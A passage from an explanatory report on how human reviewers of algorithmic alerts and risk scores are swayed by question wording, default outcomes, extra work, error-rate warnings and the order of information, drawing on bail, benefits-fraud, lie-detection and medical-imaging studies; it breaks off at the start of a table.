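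The study's 373 participants each judged ten written statements about events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half the statements were deceptive. The materials paired each topic with a possible motive for lying, such as getting more money from an insurer. Participants also saw the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly deceptive) to 50 (certainly truthful). The detector was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent of the time for others.

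People followed the more accurate detector more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their involvement either worsened the detector's performance or made no difference.

The scale may explain part of the effect of confidence. Someone who always answers zero is 45 points from a verdict of −45 but only five points from one of −5. This wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than equally confident verdicts of truthfulness. Loconte and colleagues point to people's overconfidence in their ability to detect lies, the social cost of calling someone a liar, and truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious.

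They also describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in which people without AI support were less willing to accuse others. Participants who chose to see the AI's verdict were more likely to follow an accusation than those who saw it automatically. A reviewer who has to open each alert may therefore react differently from one who sees the verdict automatically, even if both answer the same question.

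If reviewers tend to presume honesty, a guilt question might offset that tendency and an innocence question might strengthen it. Loconte and colleagues did not vary the wording, and their participants read personal stories, which may invite more sympathy than a list of bank transfers. Before trying other wordings, an agency could find out which way its own reviewers lean by asking them a neutral question about a sample of cases with known answers.

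## What happens when the reviewer is unsure or does nothing

Some files don't show whether the flagged person is guilty, and some alerts sit in a queue until a deadline passes. A default then settles the case, but people use that word for three different things. The first is the default outcome, which is what the system does with a case nobody decides, such as releasing a frozen payment after two days. The second is the answer that the screen makes easier to give, for instance by requiring a written reason only from reviewers who dismiss an alert. The third is what reviewers believe about flagged people before they open a file, perhaps that most of them are honest.

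The default outcome, the work needed to dismiss a flag and the reviewers' trust in the software can favour different decisions. For example, a bank might release flagged payments automatically if the reviewer does nothing, which favours the customer. The same bank might ask for two paragraphs with every dismissal and employ reviewers who trust the software, both of which favour upholding the flag. A new review question could have very different effects there than in a bank where all three favour the customer.

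### Questions that can't change the outcome

Take the invented courier files again, each of which may contain a sign of guilt, a sign of innocence, both or neither. Suppose a reviewer answers only on finding what the question asks for, and otherwise leaves the alert undecided. For the 800 guilty and 4,950 innocent people, the errors are:

| | System dismisses undecided alerts | System upholds undecided alerts |
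|---|---|---|
| Guilt question | 495 wrongful confirmations, 320 wrongful dismissals | 4,950 wrongful confirmations, no wrongful dismissals |
| Innocence question | No wrongful confirmations, 800 wrongful dismissals | 1,485 wrongful confirmations, 160 wrongful dismissals |

Two of these combinations make the review pointless, because nothing the reviewer finds can change the default outcome. If the system upholds undecided alerts and the reviewer looks only for a sign of guilt, the alert stands whether or not they find one. Likewise, looking only for a sign of innocence changes nothing when the system dismisses undecided alerts.

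Real reviewers are less literal, and many would reach a verdict even if they found nothing, based on which side they thought had the burden of proof. But the default outcome stands unless the reviewer decides to change it, and a reviewer with 50 files left may not make that decision.

Reviewers can still be unsure when the question is two-sided, since evidence can be balanced or absent. Suppose they leave one alert in five undecided, among guilty and innocent people alike. Dismissing those alerts adds 160 wrongful dismissals, and upholding them adds 990 wrongful confirmations. An agency could instead send the undecided alerts to a second reviewer, but that person will also be unsure about some.

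### Kentucky's recommended release

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 gave judges a weaker kind of default. It recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. The score came from a checklist of items such as pending charges and missed court dates, and 13 points or fewer out of 24 counted as low or moderate. A court officer described the case to the judge by phone, and the judge decided within minutes. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

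The law marked one answer as expected and placed a small burden on judges who chose the other. This was not strictly a default outcome, because the judge still had to decide every case.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The state calculated the scores the same way before and after the change, and judges could hear a defendant's risk level even before it. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Across about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

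Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges had little need for an algorithm to identify these defendants as low-risk, so the label is unlikely to have changed their minds.

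Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. As McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out, a judge's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

$$P(\text{misconduct})\times K_M > P(\text{detention})\times K_J$$

K_M is the blame the judge expects if a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, and K_J is how much the judge minds jailing someone who can't pay. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent, the chance that money bail leads to detention is 50 per cent, K_M is 10 and K_J is 3. The expected downside for the judge is then 2 for release (0.2 × 10) and 1.5 for money bail (0.5 × 3), so the judge sets money bail. If being able to point to the legislature's recommendation lowers K_M to 6, the expected downside of release falls to 1.2 (0.2 × 6), and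 the judge releases the defendant even though the estimate of risk hasn't changed.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for this account. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Still, the Kentucky data don't show that blame was the only cause. Judges may also have disliked having to give a reason, or taken the law as an instruction about how harsh to be.

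Reviewers of alerts face much the same risk of blame as judges, because dismissing an alert on someone who later turns out to be guilty looks far worse than a wrongful confirmation that nobody discovers. A written rule such as "Dismiss unless the file shows guilt" might therefore make reviewers more willing to dismiss alerts, partly because they could cite it if they turned out to be wrong.

The recommendation had a large effect, but judges could still ignore it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the presumption in about two-thirds of cases.

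*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports Albright's finding that judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. This widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. Megan Stevenson, who had studied the reform earlier, told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black.

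As written, the default protected both groups equally, and the override undid part of that protection. But overrides can also correct an algorithm's mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child-welfare hotline whose workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. An agency can't tell from the number of overrides whether they are undoing protection or correcting mistakes. It would have to record them by group and investigate a sample.

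Lee and colleagues also ran their own field experiment, on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score shown to admissions officers. The models placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission. The scores came with no recommended action. Bail and university admissions differ in many other ways, so the contrast with Kentucky is only suggestive, but it fits Albright's view that a recommendation can matter more than the score behind it.

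### Treating silence as fraud

Michigan let a default outcome decide whole cases. In 2013, its unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that searched the previous six years of benefit claims for discrepancies. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes what followed.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant rather than to a reviewer. It posted the questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in, and the agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them about it. If a claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency charged more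 than 40,000 people and demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest.

MiDAS created some of the discrepancies itself by spreading a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, the system would assign them about $462 for every week and treat the seven truthful reports as false.

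Not responding then counted against people again. They had 30 days to appeal, but the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address or failed to send them, so most people learned of the decision after the deadline.

A later audit of more than 22,000 fraud determinations found that about 93 per cent, or at least 20,000, were wrong. Gilman says the agency carried out the audit, but a federal appeals court she quotes attributes it to the state's Auditor General. The error rate may be different for the rest of the 40,000 determinations, which the audit did not cover.

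A missing reply was almost worthless as evidence. In the worked example, suppose 95 per cent of the guilty and 90 per cent of the innocent never answer, mostly because they never see the questionnaire. A missing reply then raises the chance of guilt from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. A system that recorded fraud for everyone who didn't reply would wrongly accuse 4,455 of the 4,950 innocent people.

Michigan stopped making automated determinations in 2015, and a 2017 law requires a human to take part. How much that protects claimants may depend on what the agency asks the reviewer. A reviewer asked "Has the claimant explained this discrepancy?" would reach the same result as MiDAS whenever the claimant hadn't replied. A reviewer asked "What shows that the claimant meant to deceive us?" would find it harder to rely on an unanswered questionnaire, because failing to reply isn't evidence of intent.

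### When one answer takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort directly in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table, they placed a figure that they described as the AI's and asked, "Is this correct?" They had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

All participants could accept a figure by choosing "Correct". Half could reject one by choosing "Incorrect", while the other half also had to find the right figure and type it in. The researchers also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would get a £0.75 bonus. They scored participants' answers on the last seven tables, four of which contained an error.

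People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more of its errors but made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent, but a statistical model that allowed for other differences between participants showed no change in accuracy.

In the terms used for alerts, the extra work mainly moved the criterion towards accepting the machine's output. It may also have made people check more carefully, since someone looking for the right figure sometimes finds that the AI already had it. There were four wrong figures for every three right ones, so accuracy could rise only if the rate of unnecessary corrections fell by over a third more than the rate of missed errors rose. But the statistical model doesn't confirm that accuracy rose, so more careful checking is only a possibility.

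A shift that was harmless in that experiment could do a lot of harm in alert review, where a wrongly accepted output is a wrongful confirmation. Suppose that a dismissal form raises the share of the innocent who are wrongly confirmed by 5 percentage points and lowers the share of the guilty who are wrongly dismissed by 7 points. On Beck and colleagues' mix of tables, accuracy would hardly change. Among the 5,750 alerts, there would be about 248 more wrongful confirmations and only 56 fewer wrongful dismissals.

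Extra work can also undo the intended effect of a question. If a bank asks reviewers for evidence of innocence but requires a written justification from anyone who finds some, reporting none is easier. Similarly, if upholding an alert means writing a report for the police and dismissing it takes one click, reviewers asked to look for evidence of guilt can save work by dismissing the alert. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct its errors, so that the judges' workload doesn't depend on their verdict. They leave open whether loan officers and radiologists would react to extra work as their online participants did.

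The bonus had no consistent effect. It may have been too small or too unlikely to be won, but the researchers also suspect that the task's difficulty limited people more than their motivation did. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. They didn't simply accept whatever they didn't understand, since only 21 per cent correctly judged the AI's figure in one table where it was correct but hard to verify.

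Whether the first three figures were right or wrong also made no difference. People's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they missed fewer of its errors, although they also made more unnecessary corrections.

The sceptics had an advantage here because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. A set of mostly wrong alerts would give sceptical reviewers the same advantage, so an agency that hired for scepticism might only get reviewers who reject alerts more readily, without being any better at telling right alerts from wrong ones.

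### Presuming honesty

People's prior beliefs matter more when agreeing with a machine means calling somebody a liar than when it means accepting a wrong emissions figure, which accuses no one. In 2014, the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out truth-default theory, the idea that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. The presumption is reasonable because most people rarely lie and a small number of prolific liars tell most of the lies. A contradiction, a motive to deceive or a warning from someone else can make people suspicious.

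A reviewer could uphold few alerts because they believe the people flagged, or because they suspect a lie but don't want to accuse anyone. People may keep such suspicions to themselves because a false accusation would hurt the other person and embarrass the accuser. New evidence might persuade a reviewer who believes the person flagged, while a reviewer who fears making a false accusation might be helped more by having a second person sign off or by a promise that the first decision isn't final.

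von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, measured how an algorithm changes people's willingness to accuse. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend. Another 2,040 people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether it was true. Judges knew that half the statements were lies, and they earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They also knew that the writer was sure of a bonus only if they didn't accuse the writer of lying.

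One group of judges had no help, and another automatically saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67 per cent of the time. The other two groups could pay £0.05 to ask for the verdict, but only one of those groups received it. The rates below are calculated from the published results, with lies as the cases to be detected.

| Help for the judges | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused | d′ | c |
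|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 22.7% | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 36.9% | 23.9% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Verdict shown on request | 32.5% | 31.0% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Algorithm alone | 80.8% | 47.1% | 0.94 | −0.40 |

Without help, judges accused only 19.2 per cent of writers, although they knew that half were lying, and they were no better than chance at picking the liars. When everyone was shown the algorithm's verdict, accusations rose to 30.4 per cent, and nearly all the additional accusations were correct. When judges could ask for the verdict, they accused a similar share of writers, 31.8 per cent. They accused 31.0 per cent of truthful writers, compared with 23.9 per cent when everyone was shown the verdict, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

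When the algorithm called a statement a lie, judges who had asked for its verdict were much more likely to follow it. Of those who had paid to see the verdict, 84.9 per cent made the accusation, compared with 40.2 per cent of those who were shown it automatically. The gap partly reflects who chose to ask, since the roughly one third of judges who asked tended to think the algorithm was better than people at spotting lies. They weren't clearly more inclined to accuse in general. Those who asked but got no answer accused 28 per cent of writers, against 21 per cent for those who hadn't asked, and the difference wasn't significant.

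An investigator who runs a face search has asked for the machine's answer in this sense, unlike a bank reviewer working through a queue.

### Why this isn't simple deference

Von Schenk and colleagues found that judges who automatically saw an algorithm's verdict agreed with 87 per cent of its "true" verdicts but only 40 per cent of its "lie" verdicts. Automation bias alone would not explain this difference, because it would lead people to follow both kinds of verdict.

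Those figures can mislead in the other direction, though. About 81 per cent of judges with no help called the statement true anyway, so most of the agreement with "true" verdicts needed no influence from the algorithm. Compared with the 19.2 per cent who made accusations without help, a "true" verdict lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points and a "lie" verdict raised it by 21. The accusing verdict therefore seems to have moved people more, even though most of them rejected it. (The comparison is rough, because statements that the algorithm flagged may also have looked more suspicious to people.)

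The December 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues, which used a fictitious AI lie detector, is consistent with this. People resisted the detector most when it was confident, although the researchers had expected them to stay closer to an accurate detector as its confidence grew. On a 100-point scale, participants rated statements an average of 19 points more truthful than the detector did when it had called them deceptive, but only about 5 points more deceptive when it had called them truthful.

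This resistance made participants worse at telling truths from lies than the better detector was by itself. The detector that was right 89 per cent of the time had an AUC of 0.90, and participants who used it had one of 0.76. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guessing. It doesn't depend on where anyone sets the cut-off, so it would have stayed at 0.90 if every participant had moved every rating towards honesty by the same amount. Participants must have adjusted the ratings unevenly and lost some of the detector's information. With the detector that was right 54 per cent of the time, their AUC was 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's 0.54.

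Loconte and colleagues reported that the effect of confidence on accusations differed between the accurate and inaccurate detectors. This finding is less secure, because it disappeared when they put back the 120 participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. People who thought they could outperform the detector tended to depart further from it, which fits the researchers' suggestion of overconfidence.

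Both experiments concern lies told by ordinary people, and half of the statements were false. An accusation rate of 19 per cent of writers was far too low there, but it would be more than enough for alerts of which 14 per cent are correct. An alert is also a warning from a third party, which can stop people from presuming honesty.

Some offices presume guilt instead. In the Netherlands, the tax authority adopted an automated system in 2013 to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents. According to Gilman, parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why they were suspected. A parliamentary investigation later criticised an attitude of mistrust based on the assumption that 80 per cent of recipients were fraudsters. A guilt question might balance the leniency of von Schenk and colleagues' judges, but it would only have reinforced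 the suspicion in the Dutch tax authority.

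## Telling reviewers how often alerts are wrong and what errors cost

An agency can correct assumptions like those at the Dutch tax authority by telling reviewers how often its alerts are right. It can also warn them that the software makes mistakes, or describe what a mistake does to the person affected. This information can appear on the screen with the review question or in the training manual, and it may change reviewers' answers even when the question stays the same.

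Some of these sentences give reviewers new information, and the agency may want that information to change their decisions. Others restate the same information in different words. For example, "20 per cent of recommendations are wrong" and "80 per cent of recommendations are correct" describe the same performance, so if they lead to different decisions, the wording must be the cause. Strictly speaking, only the effect of rewording is framing, although researchers often use the term for both effects.

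### Error rates that are easy to confuse

In the earlier worked example, the software is right about 94,850 of the 100,000 people it screens, yet 86 per cent of its alerts are wrong. A training manual could truthfully say "The software is 95 per cent accurate" or "Six in seven alerts are wrong". The first figure covers everyone the software screens, while the second covers only the people it flags. Reviewers see only flagged people, so they need the second figure. A reviewer who took 95 per cent as the chance that a flagged person is guilty would demand far too little evidence.

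A true statement that most alerts are wrong should make a reviewer more cautious about confirming them, which also increases wrongful dismissals. Suppose the reviewer who correctly judges nine in ten guilty people and nine in ten innocent people has assumed that half of all alerts are right, and then learns that only 14 per cent are. If both errors are equally harmful, the best criterion (c) rises from 0 to 0.71. After that change, the reviewer wrongly confirms 115 alerts instead of 495 but wrongly dismisses 227 instead of 80. Total errors fall from 575 to 342, with no improvement in discernment (d′). More wrongful dismissals therefore do not prove that a warning has failed, though they do mean that more guilty people go free.

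### "20 per cent wrong" and "80 per cent correct"

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the strict kind of framing on 175 university students. The students played clinicians checking tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample mixed dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. For 60 samples, a label showed an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for ten samples, all with 40 per cent dark cells. The students then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

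One group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 per cent were correct, and a third got no figure. Two later experiments replaced the figures with a general warning. The table shows how often people misjudged samples of the type that the AI got wrong. The percentages for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment and group | Errors during AI support | Errors afterwards, without AI |
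|---|---|---|
| 1: "20 per cent wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80 per cent correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI support | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors protects people more than emphasising its accuracy. The order of the groups in the first experiment fits that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The only significant difference was between the group told "20 per cent wrong" and the group given no figure, in the second half of the AI-supported phase. The two framings did not differ significantly. The published averages and standard deviations give a gap between them of 7 percentage points during AI support, with a standard error of about 6. Detecting a real gap of that size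 would take roughly 310 people per group, and these groups had 64 and 52.

Earlier results conflict. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found that the same two descriptions changed how people used an aid for spotting letters. Kim and Song found no difference between the two descriptions in a desert-survival exercise, but people who read either figure were less willing to accept the AI's advice than people who read none. Whether reviewers get a figure at all may matter more than how it is worded.

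After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true rate was 16.7 per cent. The group given no figure came closest, at 22.3 per cent, but made the most errors by following the AI. The "20 per cent wrong" group guessed 27.3 per cent and the "80 per cent correct" group 35 per cent. A good estimate of the overall error rate evidently didn't help people recognise which recommendations to doubt. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that six in seven alerts are wrong still has to work out which ones are right.

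### A general warning, tested twice

In the second experiment, all 198 participants read that AI can help to reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The warning adds information, or at least a reminder, so it isn't framing in the strict sense. Warned participants made significantly fewer errors on the samples the AI got wrong.

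The third experiment used the same warning with 243 people, but it made almost no difference while the AI was on. The warning probably helps a little, since the average of the two results, weighted by their precision, is a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 16.

Taking the AI away helped far more than the warning did. On the samples the AI got wrong, even warned participants made eight times as many errors as people who never had its support. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI still did worse, misjudging about 6 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for people without it.

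Some of the AI's influence lasted after it was switched off. Vicente and Matute think the warning limited this, because the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI support, while the warned group didn't. But the warned and unwarned groups again did not differ significantly from each other. Reviewers who have spent months with an alert system might repeat its mistakes in cases they judge without it, whether or not they were warned.

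The warnings that worked seemed to improve discernment, since people followed fewer wrong recommendations and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. But scepticism carried little risk in this task, because anyone who ignored the AI and looked at the cells could usually see the answer. A bank reviewer who ignores an alert still has an ambiguous file, so the same warning might make that reviewer dismiss correct alerts along with wrong ones.

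The second and third experiments also varied the type of mistake the AI made. In the second, the warning cut errors from 35 to 15 per cent when the AI called healthy samples diseased (the equivalent of a wrong alert) and from 24 to 19 per cent when it missed the disease. The difference between those reductions wasn't significant, and the third experiment didn't show that the type of mistake mattered either.

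### An order to ignore the prompts

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested a much blunter warning. People without medical training searched mammograms (breast X-rays) into which the researchers had copied images of tumours. Some mammograms had a red box (the prompt) marking a suspicious area, as detection software does in clinics. Each of the three experiments had only 20 people per wording.

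In the first, one group read that the prompts greatly help people find cancers, while the other read that the prompts "are likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The two groups didn't differ measurably in missed tumours, false alarms, d′ or c.

For the second experiment, Kunar and Watson strengthened both messages. They told the benefits group that the prompts had accurately predicted where cancers were, and asked them to use the prompts. They told the costs group that people rely on the prompts instead of searching properly, that "Often the CAD cues are INCORRECT", and that participants should ignore the prompts. When a prompt was wrong, the costs group made fewer false alarms (t(38) = 2.29, p = 0.03, d = 0.72) and missed fewer cancers (t(38) = 2.19, p = 0.04, d = 0.69) than the benefits group. When a prompt was right, the two groups missed similar numbers of cancers.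 The paper plots the raw error rates but doesn't list them, so the effect sizes given here (d) are in standard deviations.

By the usual test, the costs group showed better discernment, since with wrong prompts its d′ was higher (p < 0.001) and its c was about the same. However, the improvement in missed cancers may have little bearing on alerts. A wrong prompt on an image with a cancer marked the wrong place, so a person who disregarded it could find the tumour elsewhere. A bank reviewer might similarly focus on a flagged transfer and overlook an incriminating one elsewhere in the file. But if the customer is innocent, there is no incriminating transfer to find, and only the result on false alarms applies.

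Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing. The cost wording combined a claim about reliability, a warning about people's habits and an instruction. The other group received the opposite instruction. Without a group that received neither message, we can't tell whether the warning helped one group or the encouragement harmed the other.

The size of the effect is also very uncertain because the sample is small. With 20 people in each group, a d of 0.72 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 1.4. In their Bayesian analysis, Kunar and Watson rate the evidence for fewer false alarms and fewer missed cancers as "anecdotal", the weakest grade on their scale.

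Their third experiment is closer to the review of alerts because only 10 per cent of its 1,000 images contained a cancer. By image count, 245 of the 305 prompts (80 per cent) marked an area without a tumour, compared with 45 of 105 (43 per cent) in the second experiment. The costs group again made fewer false alarms when prompts were wrong (d = 0.96, p = 0.005). This time it didn't miss fewer cancers, nor did it miss significantly more, though a moderate rise could easily go undetected in an experiment this small. The group's d′ was higher and its criterion stricter, which means people were better at telling whether a cancer was present and more reluctant to report one.

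An agency can't tell reviewers to ignore alerts, since the alert is the reason they opened the file. The nearest usable instruction is probably "Judge this file as you would if the software had not flagged it." It is unclear whether that would work on trained staff. In the second experiment, participants spent under two seconds on each image.

### Doubts about the cases that the software passed

A warning about mistakes can make people suspicious of the wrong cases. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments in which 2,692 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 24 Covid-19 news items from 1 to 7. Half the items were fake. All of the fake items and none of the real ones carried a label saying that an AI system disputed them.

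In the second experiment, some participants also saw a bar chart of the AI's reasons. One version scored each story's source, content and reader comments for credibility, in blue, and the other scored them for falsity, in red.

| What participants saw | Rating of fake news | Rating of real news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label only | 3.17 | 5.48 | 2.31 |
| Label and credibility chart | 3.22 | 5.41 | 2.19 |
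| Label and falsity chart | 2.89 | 5.33 | 2.44 |

Seo and colleagues emphasise that the falsity chart lowered belief in fake news. But ratings of real news also fell slightly, and the effect of the charts did not differ significantly between real and fake stories, so people may just have become more sceptical of everything. The charts also weren't equivalent descriptions. The researchers changed the colour and used the same scores in both, so a source could get 4 out of 5 for credibility in one chart and 4 out of 5 for falsity in the other.

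In the third experiment, participants read for half the stories that the AI could be "pretty unreliable, so it probably will make a lot of mistakes", and for the other half that it was reliable and probably wouldn't. Calling the AI unreliable left belief in the labelled fake stories almost unchanged (2.16 against 2.14) but lowered belief in real stories from 5.68 to 5.35, so the gap between real and fake news shrank. Participants apparently began to suspect that the AI had missed some fakes.

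A border officer who hears that the software makes a lot of mistakes could reasonably respond by questioning more of the passengers it didn't flag, because "mistakes" covers both wrong alerts and missed offenders. "Most people this software flags are innocent" is less likely to be read that way, but it has to be true. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

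### The warning that Wisconsin requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning before judges use algorithmic risk scores in sentencing. According to ProPublica, the warnings must flag the tool's "limitations and cautions". The court cited ProPublica's own investigation of COMPAS, the software that produces the scores. That investigation found that, among defendants who did not go on to commit crimes, the software wrongly labelled black people as future criminals at twice the rate of white people.

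*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) is the closest test of such a warning in cases where software has judged people. They gave 50 past cases with known outcomes to 878 Americans who had jury experience but no legal training. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the court's warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates. The warnings did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference.

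A person's estimate of risk can change without changing their decision. A participant who refuses bail whenever the risk is above 50 per cent will still refuse it if their estimate falls from 70 per cent to 60. Any trial of a warning on reviewers should therefore record which alerts they uphold, because a questionnaire about trust or suspicion might show an effect even when the decisions about flagged people stay the same.

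Telling people what an alert is based on may be more useful than telling them that it might be wrong. In a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, people followed an imperfect aid's advice more and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid took into account (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*). Following advice more often would be a poor outcome where most alerts are wrong, but a reviewer who knows that an alert is based on a cash payment and a missing suitcase can at least look for other kinds of evidence.

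### Describing the harm

Participants in these experiments weren't told how badly an error would hurt someone. Kunar and Watson's cost wording described the danger of relying on prompts, but not what a false alarm does to a patient. Vicente and Matute expected participants to treat a missed disease as worse than a false diagnosis, but found no clear difference. They suggest this may be because the participants, who weren't clinicians, didn't weigh the two errors differently, and they propose spelling out the costs in future work.

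In theory, describing harm should shift a reviewer's criterion without changing their discernment. It can also cancel the effect of stating the error rate. In the worked example, the best criterion returns to zero if a wrongful dismissal does about 6.2 times as much harm as a wrongful confirmation. A manual that gives only the error rate will then make reviewers too lenient, while one that describes only a missed terrorist will make them too harsh.

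It is safer to show reviewers how often alerts are wrong and the consequences of each kind of error on the same screen, for example: "About six in seven of these alerts concern innocent people. Upholding one freezes the customer's account for a month. Dismissing a correct one lets the laundering continue." Reviewers must still decide how many wrongly frozen accounts are acceptable to catch one launderer. Few agencies will want to state a number, but without one each reviewer will use their own, and two reviewers who agree on every fact in a case may still decide it differently.

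## Asking for a judgement before or after showing the alert

Reviewers usually see the alert before they judge the file, but an agency could withhold it until they have answered. The question "Is this the same person?" would then call for an independent judgement, rather than the check on a stated verdict that it calls for when the screen already shows the word "match".

Prison officials in Catalonia see a prediction from software called RisCanvi of whether a prisoner will reoffend, then press one button to confirm its assessment or another to modify it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that officials disagree with the software only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials defer too much, because the 3.2 per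 cent covers all risk levels and they may have good reason to agree about low-risk prisoners. But officials aren't asked for their own judgement first, so there is no independent judgement to compare with their final decision.

In principle, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. In the earlier worked example, the odds of guilt are 1 to 99 before any evidence, and an alert multiplies them by 16. Suppose the file also shows trips on a smuggling route, which are six times as common among the guilty. Then

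$$\frac{1}{99}\times 16\times 6=\frac{1}{99}\times 6\times 16=\frac{96}{99}$$

The chance of guilt is about 49 per cent whichever fact the reviewer learns first. If the order changes the verdict, the reviewer isn't weighing the evidence by this rule.

The rule works only if the alert and the trips are separate pieces of evidence. If the software flagged the passenger because of the trips, multiplying by both numbers counts the trips twice. A reviewer who judges the file first and then treats the alert as a second opinion can easily make this mistake.

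### How anchoring works

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.83 before reading the file starts from that number and adjusts too little as they read.

Suppose that a fair weighing of the score and the file would give a 50 per cent chance of guilt, and that reviewers always move only 60 per cent of the way from their starting point to that answer. A reviewer who starts from the software's figure of 83 stops at about 63. A reviewer who reads the file first and initially estimates 30 stops at 42 after seeing the score. If both uphold an alert when their estimate is above 50, they reach opposite verdicts on identical evidence. Judging the file first therefore replaces the software's figure as the anchor with the reviewer's first impression, which may be no better.

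An early verdict can also affect what evidence people look for, through confirmation bias. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, suggest that people who receive advice before forming a view look for evidence that supports it. People who already have a view compare the advice with that view and give it less weight. Anchoring and a one-sided search both predict that early advice will have more influence, so an experiment that only varies the order can't distinguish between them.

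### Flags before and after a video

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Two contestants each privately choose whether to split or steal a prize that averages over £13,000. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They talk for about 20 seconds beforehand and almost always promise to split, but 46 per cent steal. Viewers predicted 53.5 per cent of the choices correctly. An algorithm that used information such as contestants' expressions, speech and age got 65.6 per cent right.

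In the main experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated each contestant's chance of stealing. Some saw no flags. The others learned that the algorithm had flagged four of the clips, two as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely. They saw each flag either before the clip or after watching it and thinking about their guess. Three in four flags were right, but participants were not told this.

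| | No flags | Flag before | Flag after |
|---|---|---|---|
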